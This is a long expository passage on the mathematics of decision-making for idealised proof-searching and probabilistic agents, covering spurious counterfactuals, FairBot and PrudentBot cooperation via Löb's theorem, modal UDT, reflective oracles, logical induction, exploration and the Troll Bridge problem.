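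The diagonal step needn't be a separate line of code. *Third-person counterfactuals*, by Fallenstein, discusses an agent without such a line. The agent considers outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. If its first action provably leads to the best outcome, S can prove that the search stops there. S then proves what the agent does, and also proves that each other action leads to every possible payoff, but this does no harm because the agent never checks those payoffs.

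### Self-knowledge and self-modification

Benson-Tilsen isn't happy with the diagonal step, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. For a single choice the agent loses little, since it can still prove what each action would lead to and can find out afterwards what it did. The loss is greater when an agent has to predict its own later choices, as player X must in Rabinowicz's game. If X also uses the diagonal step for its last move, a sound S can't prove what that move will be. X then has no provable payoff for going up at the start, and breaks down unless it chooses both moves together as one plan.

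Benson-Tilsen also doubts whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. In a sound S the rule never does anything, which would be a good reason to delete it, but the agent can't prove that the rule never does anything. Such a proof would amount to proving that certain sentences are unprovable in S. Whether the agent might have some other reason to delete the rule is an open question.

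The rule protects an agent only from proofs in S. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only immediately before deciding to select it. Someone with a brain scan of it picturing 5 could then show that it will select 5. If the agent's S included the scan as an axiom, S would prove that the agent takes the $5, but the agent would take the $10. An agent with the diagonal step therefore can't reason in a sound system that includes such evidence about its choice.

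### The worlds in which the step fires

When S doesn't prove A ≠ a, S has a model in which the agent takes a, by Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929. A model of S is a mathematical structure in which every axiom of S is true. The ordinary numbers are a model of PA, but PA also has nonstandard models, which contain extra elements greater than every ordinary number. One of these elements may satisfy the formula for "codes a proof of a contradiction", although no ordinary number does. The sentence "PA is inconsistent" is then true in that model.

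When the agent in Newcomb's problem considers taking both boxes, it reasons about the models in which it takes both. Fallenstein asked what happens in these models. If the diagonal step doesn't fire, the agent compares the two payoffs and takes one box, as it does in reality. It takes both boxes only in models where "S proves A ≠ 2" is true, which triggers the diagonal step. The agent's prediction of what would happen if it took both boxes is therefore based entirely on models in which that step fires.

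This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where both boxes pay $1,000 in those worlds too. Fallenstein found a case where it does. Suppose the $5 note always pays $5, and the $10 note pays nothing if S proves that the agent doesn't take it, and $10 otherwise. If S is sound, an agent that takes the $10 note gets $10, because S can't have proved that the agent doesn't take it. But Slepnev's agent takes the $5 note. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent takes the $10 note, then S proves that it doesn't".

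1. Suppose S proves Q. Then S also proves that taking the $10 pays nothing.
2. Suppose the agent takes the $10 all the same. It can't have done so by comparing payoffs, unless S also proves some other payoff for the $10.
3. In that case, S proves two different payoffs for the $10, and so proves that the agent doesn't take it. If the agent took the $10 because of the diagonal step, S again proves that it doesn't take it.
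4. So Q is true.

S can carry out this argument, so it proves "if Q is provable, then Q", and by Löb's theorem it proves Q. The agent therefore finds that taking the $10 pays nothing, so it takes the $5. It sees no sign of a problem, because S proves exactly one payoff for each note. One can object that this universe is unfair, because the payoff depends on what S proves as well as on what the agent does. The argument also needn't apply to an agent that reasons in a stronger system than the one in the payoff rule. But the example shows that even when an agent can prove exactly one payoff for each action, it wouldn't always get that payoff by taking the action.

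The same models cause problems for agents that are almost identical. Slepnev claims that his agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only when the two players are the same. Suppose the players differ only in that Ann's program first checks whether S proves that she doesn't defect, while Bob's first checks whether S proves that he doesn't cooperate. In a model where S is inconsistent, the first check triggers the diagonal step, so Ann defects and Bob cooperates. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Because of that model, the only payoff Ann could prove for defecting is 3, and the only one Bob could prove for cooperating is 0. Bob therefore never cooperates. If Ann had a provable payoff for both actions, she would defect to get 3, which would require Bob to cooperate. She therefore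 has no provable payoff for at least one action, and breaks down.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a related example without an explicit diagonal step. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Suppose, inside PA, that the agent takes action 1 and PA is consistent. Then PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA can also prove that this proof exists, and so that the agent takes action 1. It therefore proves that the agent gets 10, and so that PA is consistent. This contradicts Gödel's second theorem, by which a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency. Hence PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although PA is consistent and action 1 seems to be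 worth 10.

The post uses this against a conjecture of Scott Garrabrant's, which says that if the negation of such a provable conditional is unprovable or has a much longer proof, the conditional describes what would really happen. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols, the length of the proof that action 1 pays 0 grows only with the logarithm of n, while any proof that it pays 10 must be longer than n, so the misleading payoff has the shorter proof. The post traces the error to reasoning backwards from the action to the search that caused it. In causal reasoning, one would leave the causes of the action as they were, suppose that the agent takes action 1, and follow only the effects. The post concludes that logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent.

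## When Löb's theorem settles an action, and what an outside observer can prove (from 2013)

The diagonal step prevents a sound S from proving what an agent will do, but other agents take an action only because S proves that they will. The best-known example is FairBot, a program that plays a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can read the other's source code before choosing. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

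Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied FairBot and related programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a project that began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate, so if PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

### FairBot against FairBot

An older program, CliqueBot, has the same protection. It cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each proposed it in the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. The two programs would therefore defect against each other.

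FairBot searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's rule, p is true if and only if PA proves p, so PA proves p ↔ □p. Half of this equivalence is □p → p, so by Löb's theorem PA proves p. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even though mutual defection also seemed to fit the equivalence, just as falsity seemed to fit the sentence H that Henkin asked about. Slepnev had already shown this result in an unpublished 2012 draft.

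Since FairBot's opponent is a copy of itself, FairBot proves what it will do before doing it, and it acts because of the proof. Its rule is "do as predicted", so either announcement would come true, and the way the rule is written determines which one S makes. Suppose instead that a program defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. If p now means "this program defects against itself", then p ↔ □p holds again, so by Löb's theorem the program defects.

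The result holds even if the two programs are not identical. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. □B → A and □A → B, from the two programs' rules.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both gives a proof of each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The programs may be in different languages and may even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems prove everything PA does. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, a FairBot that assumes PA is consistent and one that assumes it is inconsistent still cooperate with each other.

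A real FairBot has to stop searching at some limit, so the argument needs Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. It applies to a series of sentences p(k), one for each number k. Suppose S proves, for all large k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. If f(k) grows fast enough compared with the number of digits in k, then S proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k.

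For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with a limit of k symbols cooperate. They therefore cooperate once the limit is large enough. If the limit is too small, neither program finds a proof and both defect.

Slepnev's first agent can't find an early proof of its own action in this way, because it would go on to prove enormous payoffs for the actions it doesn't take. FairBot searches for a proof of only one sentence and stops when it finds one.

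### PrudentBot and a chain of worlds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although FairBot would get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting such opponents by joking that you wouldn't infect your friends to thank a cold virus for not mutating and putting you in hospital.

Their PrudentBot cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
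- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PrudentBot needs PA+1 for its second condition. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that no such proof exists, but PA+1 can. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against CooperateBot.

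An agent that asked only how its opponent would treat it could not do this. If it provably cooperated with FairBot, FairBot would provably cooperate with it. On that question, FairBot and CooperateBot would look the same, so the agent would cooperate with both.

PrudentBot isn't the best possible program either. For any two of these agents that behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

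Barasz and colleagues work out such matches with provability logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain letters for sentences, the usual logical connectives and □. It has D1 as a rule, and its axioms are D2 and □(□A → A) → □A, a version of Löb's theorem. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form.

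A modal agent is one whose action depends only on whether certain statements about its opponent's actions are provable. When two modal agents meet, their actions satisfy equations such as p ↔ □p, in which the actions on the right appear only inside □. By the fixed-point theorem, which the logician Johan van Benthem credits to Dick de Jongh, Giovanni Sambin and Claudio Bernardi, every such equation has a solution that doesn't mention p. A mechanical procedure finds the solution, and any two solutions are equivalent. For example, the solution of p ↔ □p is "true", and that of p ↔ ¬□p, the equation for Gödel's sentence, is "PA is consistent".

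We can also solve these equations by hand on a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At any world, □P is true if P is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so □P is true there for every P, even a contradiction. World 0 represents the nonstandard models in which PA is inconsistent. At world 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

What an agent does at one world depends only on the worlds below it, so we can work out its action at each world in turn, starting from world 0. After finitely many worlds the action stops changing, and that final action is the one the agent really takes. PA proves that the agent takes an action exactly when the agent takes it at every world, and PA+n proves this exactly when the agent takes it at every world from n upwards.

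For example, when PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first condition holds at every world, so its action depends only on the second condition, which is that PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot.

- **World 0:** Everything is provable, so PrudentBot cooperates.
- **World 1:** The only lower world is 0, where the extra axiom of PA+1 is false. PA+1 therefore still proves everything, and PrudentBot cooperates.
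- **World 2:** The axiom is true at world 1, and CooperateBot cooperates there. PA+1 no longer proves that it defects, so PrudentBot defects.
- **Higher worlds:** World 1 is still among the lower worlds, so PrudentBot defects.

PrudentBot therefore defects. PA and PA+1 can't prove this, but PA+2 can. The calculation always settles, so LaVictoire and colleagues could write a program to do it. They note that for every pair of agents they define, some PA+n decides what the two do.

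### Payor's lemma

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* recommends another proof of cooperation, which Critch had suggested. The proof uses James Payor's lemma that if S proves □(□P → P) → P, then S proves P.

1. P → (□P → P), by ordinary logic.
2. □P → □(□P → P), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□P → P) → P, which is the supposition.
4. □P → P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□P → P), from line 4 by D1.
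6. P, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one needs neither D3 nor a sentence that refers to itself.

The post uses the lemma to design a new FairBot that cooperates if PA proves "if it is provable that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Against itself, its action satisfies p ↔ □(□p → p). One direction of this equivalence is the lemma's supposition, so it cooperates. The post describes this proof as appealing because it needs only two levels of worlds, while a similar proof for the original FairBot needed four, and two felt like the right depth for a person imagining an opponent who is imagining them.

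But the new program always does what the original FairBot would do. Let A be "the new FairBot cooperates" and B be "its opponent cooperates". Then A ↔ □(□A → B). If B is provable, so is □A → B, and A follows. Conversely, if A is true, then □A → B is provable. Since A is equivalent to a provability statement, D3 makes A provable, and □A provable too, so B is provable. Therefore A ↔ □B, which is the original rule. The writer reached the same conclusion in a July 2026 follow-up, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. The lemma may still be useful if □ stands for something that satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3.

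### Modal updateless decision theory

Slepnev also restated his oracle agent in provability logic, and the result became known as modal updateless decision theory. This agent has no separate diagonal step. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it tries its actions in a fixed order. It takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome being considered, or a default action if it finds no proof for any outcome.

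*From halting oracles to modal logic*, posted in February 2015, works through a choice between payoffs of 10 and 5, which here are the $10 and $5 notes. The agent first checks whether PA proves "if I take the $10, I get $10". PA proves this from the universe's code, so the agent takes the $10. PA can also prove that this proof exists, and from that and the agent's code it proves that the agent takes the $10. This proof about the agent's own action does no harm, because the agent stops after its first check and never looks at what PA proves about the $5.

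The order in which the agent considers the actions affects what PA can prove, but not which note the agent takes. Suppose it first asks whether PA proves "if I take the $5, I get $10". Since the $5 note pays only $5, that statement is equivalent to "I don't take the $5", and so to "I take the $10". If PA proved that the agent takes the $10, the agent would therefore take the $5. Otherwise, its next question leads it to take the $10. If p means "the agent takes the $10", then p ↔ ¬□p, which makes p equivalent to "PA is consistent". The agent does take the $10, which PA+1 can prove but PA can't.

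### Optimality and evil problems

Fallenstein proved that modal updateless decision theory is optimal in a certain sense, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* extends the proof. The result covers problems in which PA proves that the outcome depends only on the action taken, not on the program that chose it. For every such problem, there is a number n such that the agent gets the best outcome any agent could get if it searches for proofs in PA+n instead of PA.

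This is because some PA+n proves which outcome each action really leads to. There are finitely many of these facts, and each corresponds to a formula whose truth value stops changing somewhere along the chain of worlds. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+n can therefore prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It won't stop earlier at a proof that some action leads to a better outcome, since it would then take that action and make PA+n unsound.

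Fallenstein's first version added the facts about each problem as a special axiom. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that a strong enough consistency axiom would suffice instead. Paul Christiano suggested comparing the agent with a particular rival. If the agent's system can prove the rival's action and outcome, the agent does at least as well.

No single n works for all problems. A contributor to LessWrong showed this with what became known as evil problems. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons, left or right. The world program computes which button modal updateless decision theory would press here if it searched for proofs in PA. It pays $5 for pressing that button and $10 for pressing the other one. The payment depends only on which button the agent presses, so the problem meets the theorem's condition. But the agent that searches PA always presses the button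 the world program computed, so it gets $5, while a program that always presses the other button gets $10.

One reader objected that the rivals do better only by computing for longer than the agent. This is a reasonable defence of the agent if the rival has to compute the agent's choice, but a program that always presses the same button may get the $10 by luck.

The theorem no longer applies when the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in one problem only if PA proves that it presses left, and in a second only if PA proves that it presses right. A program that always presses left succeeds in the first, and one that always presses right succeeds in the second. But no agent that chooses based only on what is provable succeeds in both, because it would have to press left at every world in the first problem and right at every world in the second. At world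 0 every statement counts as provable, so the agent presses the same button in both problems.

### Which theory can prove what the agent does

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asked which system can prove that Slepnev's agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, since S can't. The chain of worlds gives an exact answer. Suppose S is PA, and the agent applies the diagonal step to one box (A = 1) before two boxes (A = 2).

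| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does S prove A ≠ 1? | yes | no | no |
| Does S prove A ≠ 2? | yes | yes | no |
| What the agent takes | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Reason | diagonal step | diagonal step | comparison of payoffs |

At world 0, everything is provable, so the agent takes one box as soon as it checks whether S proves A ≠ 1. At world 1, S proves whatever is true at world 0, including A ≠ 2, so the agent takes both boxes. At world 2, S proves neither A ≠ 1 nor A ≠ 2, because the agent took one box at world 0 and both boxes at world 1. The agent then compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box, and the same happens at every higher world.

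S doesn't prove that the agent takes one box, because at world 1 it takes both. Adding the axiom "S is consistent" removes only world 0, which rules out the diagonal step for A = 1, the action tested first. But world 1 remains, so the enlarged system can't prove that the agent takes one box either.

We need the axiom "S does not prove its own inconsistency" to exclude the diagonal step for the second action. This axiom is false at worlds 0 and 1 and true at every higher world, so S with this axiom proves that the agent takes one box. The axiom also means that PA+1 is consistent, so the system that predicts the agent is PA+2. Anyone who thinks PA is sound should accept both axioms.

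If the agent tests two boxes first, the weaker axiom is enough. The agent then takes both boxes only at world 0. At world 1, S proves A ≠ 1, so the diagonal step makes it take one box, and from world 2 upwards it takes one box by comparing payoffs. PA+1 can therefore prove that the agent takes one box. PA+1 cannot rule out that the agent does so by the diagonal step, but this no longer affects the prediction.

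So the agent's action is unprovable only relative to a particular system. The agent can't avoid this limit by searching for proofs in PA+2, because its diagonal step would then apply to those proofs. It would still take one box, but only a stronger system could prove that it does.

The evil problem has the same pattern. Suppose the agent that searches PA considers the left button first. The agent can never get $10, so a proof of "if I press left, I get $10" would amount to a proof that it doesn't press left, and the agent would respond to that proof by pressing left. The same holds for the right button. If the agent finds neither proof, it presses left for $5. It therefore presses left at world 0, right at world 1, and left from world 2 upwards. PA+2 proves that it presses left, so an agent that searches PA+2 can press right and get $10.

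*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that a strong system can fail to predict an agent that uses weaker ones when the system's own predictions affect the payoffs. The post considers an "escalating" agent that moves to a stronger system after each unsuccessful search, so that later searches can use the fact that earlier ones failed. Patrick LaVictoire had conjectured that PA+n can predict this agent in simple problems if n is larger than the number of searches.

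Suppose the agent can take a $5 note or a cheque. The cheque pays $10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes the note, and nothing otherwise. At worlds 0 to 100, PA+100 proves everything, so the cheque pays $10 and the agent takes it. At world 101, the agent still takes the cheque, because the cheque has paid $10 at every lower world. But PA+100 no longer proves that the agent takes the note, so the cheque pays nothing. From world 102 upwards, the agent takes the note.

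So the agent takes the note, although PA+100 can't prove that it does. PA+102 can prove it, but the payoff rule doesn't depend on what PA+102 proves.

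## Self-prediction with probabilities instead of proofs (from 2015)

If a program receives a prediction of its output and does the opposite, any definite prediction will be false, but a probabilistic one can still be correct if the program's output is random with the predicted probabilities. Since 2015, several researchers have used probabilities to describe agents that can predict their own actions when they can't find a proof in time. This removes some obstacles that proof-searching agents face, but an agent still has trouble estimating what an option would yield when it expects not to take it.

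### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with a game called matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If each could predict the other, the first would show whatever the second shows and the second would show the opposite of the first, which is impossible. An oracle that determines whether ordinary programs halt doesn't help, because players that use the oracle aren't ordinary programs.

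A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question specifies a threshold p and a program M that outputs 0 or 1 and may toss coins.

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

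Let M be the program that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q is more than one half, the oracle must always answer yes, so q = 1 and M never outputs 1, a contradiction. If 1 − q is less than one half, the oracle must always answer no, so q = 0 and M always outputs 1, also a contradiction. M must therefore output 1 with probability exactly one half, where the rules allow the oracle to randomise. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the same argument shows that M outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and the oracle answers yes with probability 0.2.

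Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that a single oracle can satisfy these rules for all such programs at once. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, like the proof that a pollster can announce a true forecast if voters' responses change continuously with the forecast. Without randomisation, the oracle's answer would jump from no to yes at the threshold. Letting it answer randomly there fills the gap. The correct prediction of M is therefore "1 with probability one half", which gives no information about what M will output on any particular run.

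### When a maximiser's action is left open

The same oracle can run a maximiser. Scale the agent's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so that $10 is worth 1 and $5 is worth 0.5. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u($10) − u($5) + 1) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. The agent takes the $10 if the oracle answers yes and the $5 if it answers no. Here the probability is 0.75, so the oracle always answers yes and the agent always takes the $10. If the two notes were worth the same, the probability would be exactly one half and the oracle could give either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the oracle's rules determine the agent's action when one option is best and leave it undetermined only when the options tie.

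An untied agent can also learn its action in advance. It could first ask whether it takes the $10 with probability greater than 0.99, get the answer yes, and then ask its usual question about E. The first answer does no harm because nothing else in the program uses it. The agent works out the value of the $5 using a separate program from its designer, which takes an action as input and returns the outcome that action would cause. It doesn't suppose "I take the $5" and draw conclusions. This makes the agent a causal decision theorist, but the designer has to decide which parts of the world depend on the action. Nesov thought the agent should work this out for itself.

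A tie can also result from the prediction. In Death in Damascus, suppose Death chooses a city by running the man's program. The oracle answers each question independently, so Death learns how likely the man is to go to Aleppo but not where he will actually go. If that probability were less than one half, Aleppo would be the better choice, and the oracle would have to send him there every time. If it were more than one half, the oracle would have to keep him in Damascus. Both cases are contradictory, so he goes to Aleppo with probability one half, and the two cities tie. If the journey lowers his utility by 1, the probability is 0.45, the same as for the ratifiable coin toss.

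When several of these agents play a game, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, each shows heads half the time. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. If drivers only need to keep to the same side of the road, they all drive on the left with one oracle and on the right with another. The agents' programs and preferences don't determine which side they use.

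Later work brought reflective oracles somewhat closer to what real computers can do. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that one of them is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at each of its probabilities that converge on the right value, though we may not know how close any given guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work to give limit-computable strategies that approach a Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are playing.

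### Logical induction

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences that it has not yet proved or disproved. It is computable, so it needs no oracle. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016) and gave a shorter account in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). One of their examples is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory requires a probability of 0 or 1 for this claim because arithmetic determines whether it is true, but a person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%.

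The inductor treats its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 10% means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 10 cents. Each day the inductor publishes new prices, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders are programs that compute each day's trades in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues report that a program can compute such prices for any theorem prover, but that their own program is inefficient.

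Suppose an agent faces the $5 and $10 notes every day and always takes the $10. A transcript of each day's run proves what the agent does, but the theorem prover may take years to find that proof. If the price of "the agent takes the $10 on day n" stayed near 80 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and eventually collect $1 for each. The inductor's prices can't leave this profit available, so the price on day n of the sentence about day n approaches $1. The agent therefore becomes almost certain of its action long before it could find a proof. However, the theorem gives no useful bound on how many days the price takes to get close to $1.

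The inductor also learns its own prices. If the price of a sentence on day n is well inside the range from 60 to 70 cents, the inductor gives a probability close to 1 to the sentence stating that the day-n price is in that range, and the error shrinks as n grows.

For each day n, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the prices of these sentences stayed near 40 cents, the sentences would all be true, and a trader could profit by buying them. If the prices stayed near 60 cents, the sentences would all be false, and a trader could profit by selling them. The prices instead approach 50 cents. A trader can't profit by buying at 49.9 cents and selling at 50.1, because the definition requires its orders to change continuously with the price, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50.

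A reflective oracle and a logical inductor therefore both output "one half" for a question designed to defeat them, but for different reasons. The program that queries the oracle really does behave randomly. The inductor's prices are calculated deterministically, so each sentence is already true or false, and the price of 50 cents reflects the inductor's uncertainty about the exact result.

Logical inductors can also trust themselves in a way that formal systems cannot. By Löb's theorem, S proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it proves P anyway. But if a logical inductor learns that its future price for P will be above roughly 90 cents, it now gives P a probability of at least about 90%. The threshold has to be approximate because P could be the sentence "the future price of P will be below 90 cents", and an inductor that learned for certain that the price would be above 90 cents should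 then conclude that P is false. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities avoid the obstacle Löb's theorem creates for agents that have to prove things about their actions.

### Estimates for actions the agent doesn't take

An agent that knows its own action too well has trouble evaluating the alternatives. If a logical inductor learns that the agent always takes the $5, the probability it assigns to "the agent takes the $10" approaches 0. Philosophers encountered the extreme case in the evidential formula, which divides by the credence in an act and so is undefined when that credence is 0. When the credence is tiny but positive, the formula gives an answer that can be badly wrong.

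Suppose the market gives these prices, in dollars:

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the $10 note | 0.0010 |
| The agent takes the $10 note and gets $10 | 0.0002 |
| The agent takes the $10 note and gets nothing | 0.0008 |

The conditional probability of getting $10 is 0.0002 / 0.0010 = 0.2, so the agent values the $10 note at 0.2 × $10 = $2 and takes the $5 instead. All three sentences are then false and their shares pay nothing, so traders have very little to gain by correcting the ratio between the share prices. The price of "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" is already 0.9992, because that sentence is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. This is the five-and-ten problem again, with a bad estimate in place of a spurious proof. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about what would follow from provably false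 statements.

### Exploration

A standard remedy is exploration, in which the agent sometimes chooses an option at random. If it takes the $10 on one day in a hundred, it gets $10 on each of those days, and traders would profit if the market kept valuing the note at $2. The probability of taking the $10 also never falls to 0, so the conditional probability stays well defined.

In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (2018), by Demski and Garrabrant, a reader suggested that a little uncertainty might be enough. Garrabrant replied that the uncertainty is justified only if the agent actually takes the $10 with some small probability, and that this has drawbacks. An agent that keeps exploring will sometimes do something irreversible, such as switching itself off. It could explore very rarely and learn the rest from simulated worlds in which its random numbers came out differently, but this assumes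 that the environment doesn't react to what the agent does in those simulations.

Exploration also gives the wrong answer when a predictor knows how the agent usually chooses but can't tell when the agent is exploring. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day and chooses at random on 1% of days. The predictor fills the opaque box according to the agent's usual choice.

| The agent's usual choice | One box pays | Both boxes pay |
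|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

In either row, the agent finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it settles on both and usually gets $1,000. If it had settled on one box, it would usually have got $1,000,000. The agent measures what happens when it departs from its usual choice and the predictor doesn't foresee it, but it needs to know what would happen if its usual choice were different. If the predictor could foresee each exploration, the agent would find that one box pays $1,000,000 and both pay $1,000. Garrabrant thinks that giving an agent a true source of randomness in effect makes it a causal decision theorist. The table is consistent with this, since a causal decision theorist also takes both boxes.

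### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem for agents that use the diagonal step or explore. Demski credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat. A troll guards a bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the version for proof-searching agents, the payoffs are as follows:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
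| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent follows modal updateless decision theory, so it starts with the highest payoff. For each payoff, it tries crossing before staying, and by default it doesn't cross. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can be carried out in PA.

1. Suppose that X is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. By its program, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
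3. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. From this, PA also proves that crossing yields 10, since a false supposition implies anything. This is the first proof the agent looks for, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if X is provable, X is true.

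By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. The agent finds that crossing yields −10 and not crossing yields 0, so it doesn't cross. On the chain of worlds used in provability logic, this agent crosses only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, because the agent is treating the consistency of PA as something it could affect by crossing. Demski doesn't object to the decision not to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

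A probabilistic agent should be able to take a small risk. If it thinks PA is 99% likely to be consistent, crossing seems to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski's probabilistic agent gives probability 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything refutable. It crosses if it gives probability 0 to crossing and stays if it gives probability 0 to staying, which is a probabilistic form of the diagonal step. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected utility, staying if they tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave probability 0 to crossing.

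1. Suppose that X is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. If its credence for crossing was above 0, it was certain that crossing would yield −10. Staying yields 0, so it would have stayed.
3. Its credence for crossing was therefore 0, and it crossed because of the diagonal step.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if X is provable, X is true, and by Löb's theorem X is provable.

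The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays. The argument works for a loss of any size, so the agent would still refuse to cross if an explosion yielded only −0.000001. A slightly different agent that crossed because the odds looked good would get 10.

Demski argues that exploration doesn't help, because crossing at random also counts as a dumb reason. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by exploring, a similar argument leads the agent to refuse. Demski claims that an agent that explores and uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops, but the post omits the details. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without proving anything, can also fail to learn to cross if it tries crossing only at random. But it will cross every time if its initial estimate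 of the payoff is high enough, whereas the logical agent refuses whatever its initial beliefs.

### Disputes over refusing to cross

Some readers thought the agent was right. One paraphrased the proof-searching agent as reasoning that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has proved that its logic is consistent, which means that its logic is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Demski accepted the paraphrase but doubted the method, and gave an example from chess. A player who sees that sacrificing her queen forces checkmate in four moves shouldn't conclude that the sacrifice would fail because only bad players sacrifice their queens and a bad player would bungle the next three moves. She has to work out where the move leads before she can judge whether making it would be foolish.

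Another reader distinguished between predicting the agent and choosing for it. Someone who knows the source code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, since the agent would cross only if its logic were faulty. But the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide whether to cross. Demski agreed that this was the problem. A third reader defended the agent, arguing that it draws correct conclusions about the kind of agent it is and that it can't be certain about its own logic.

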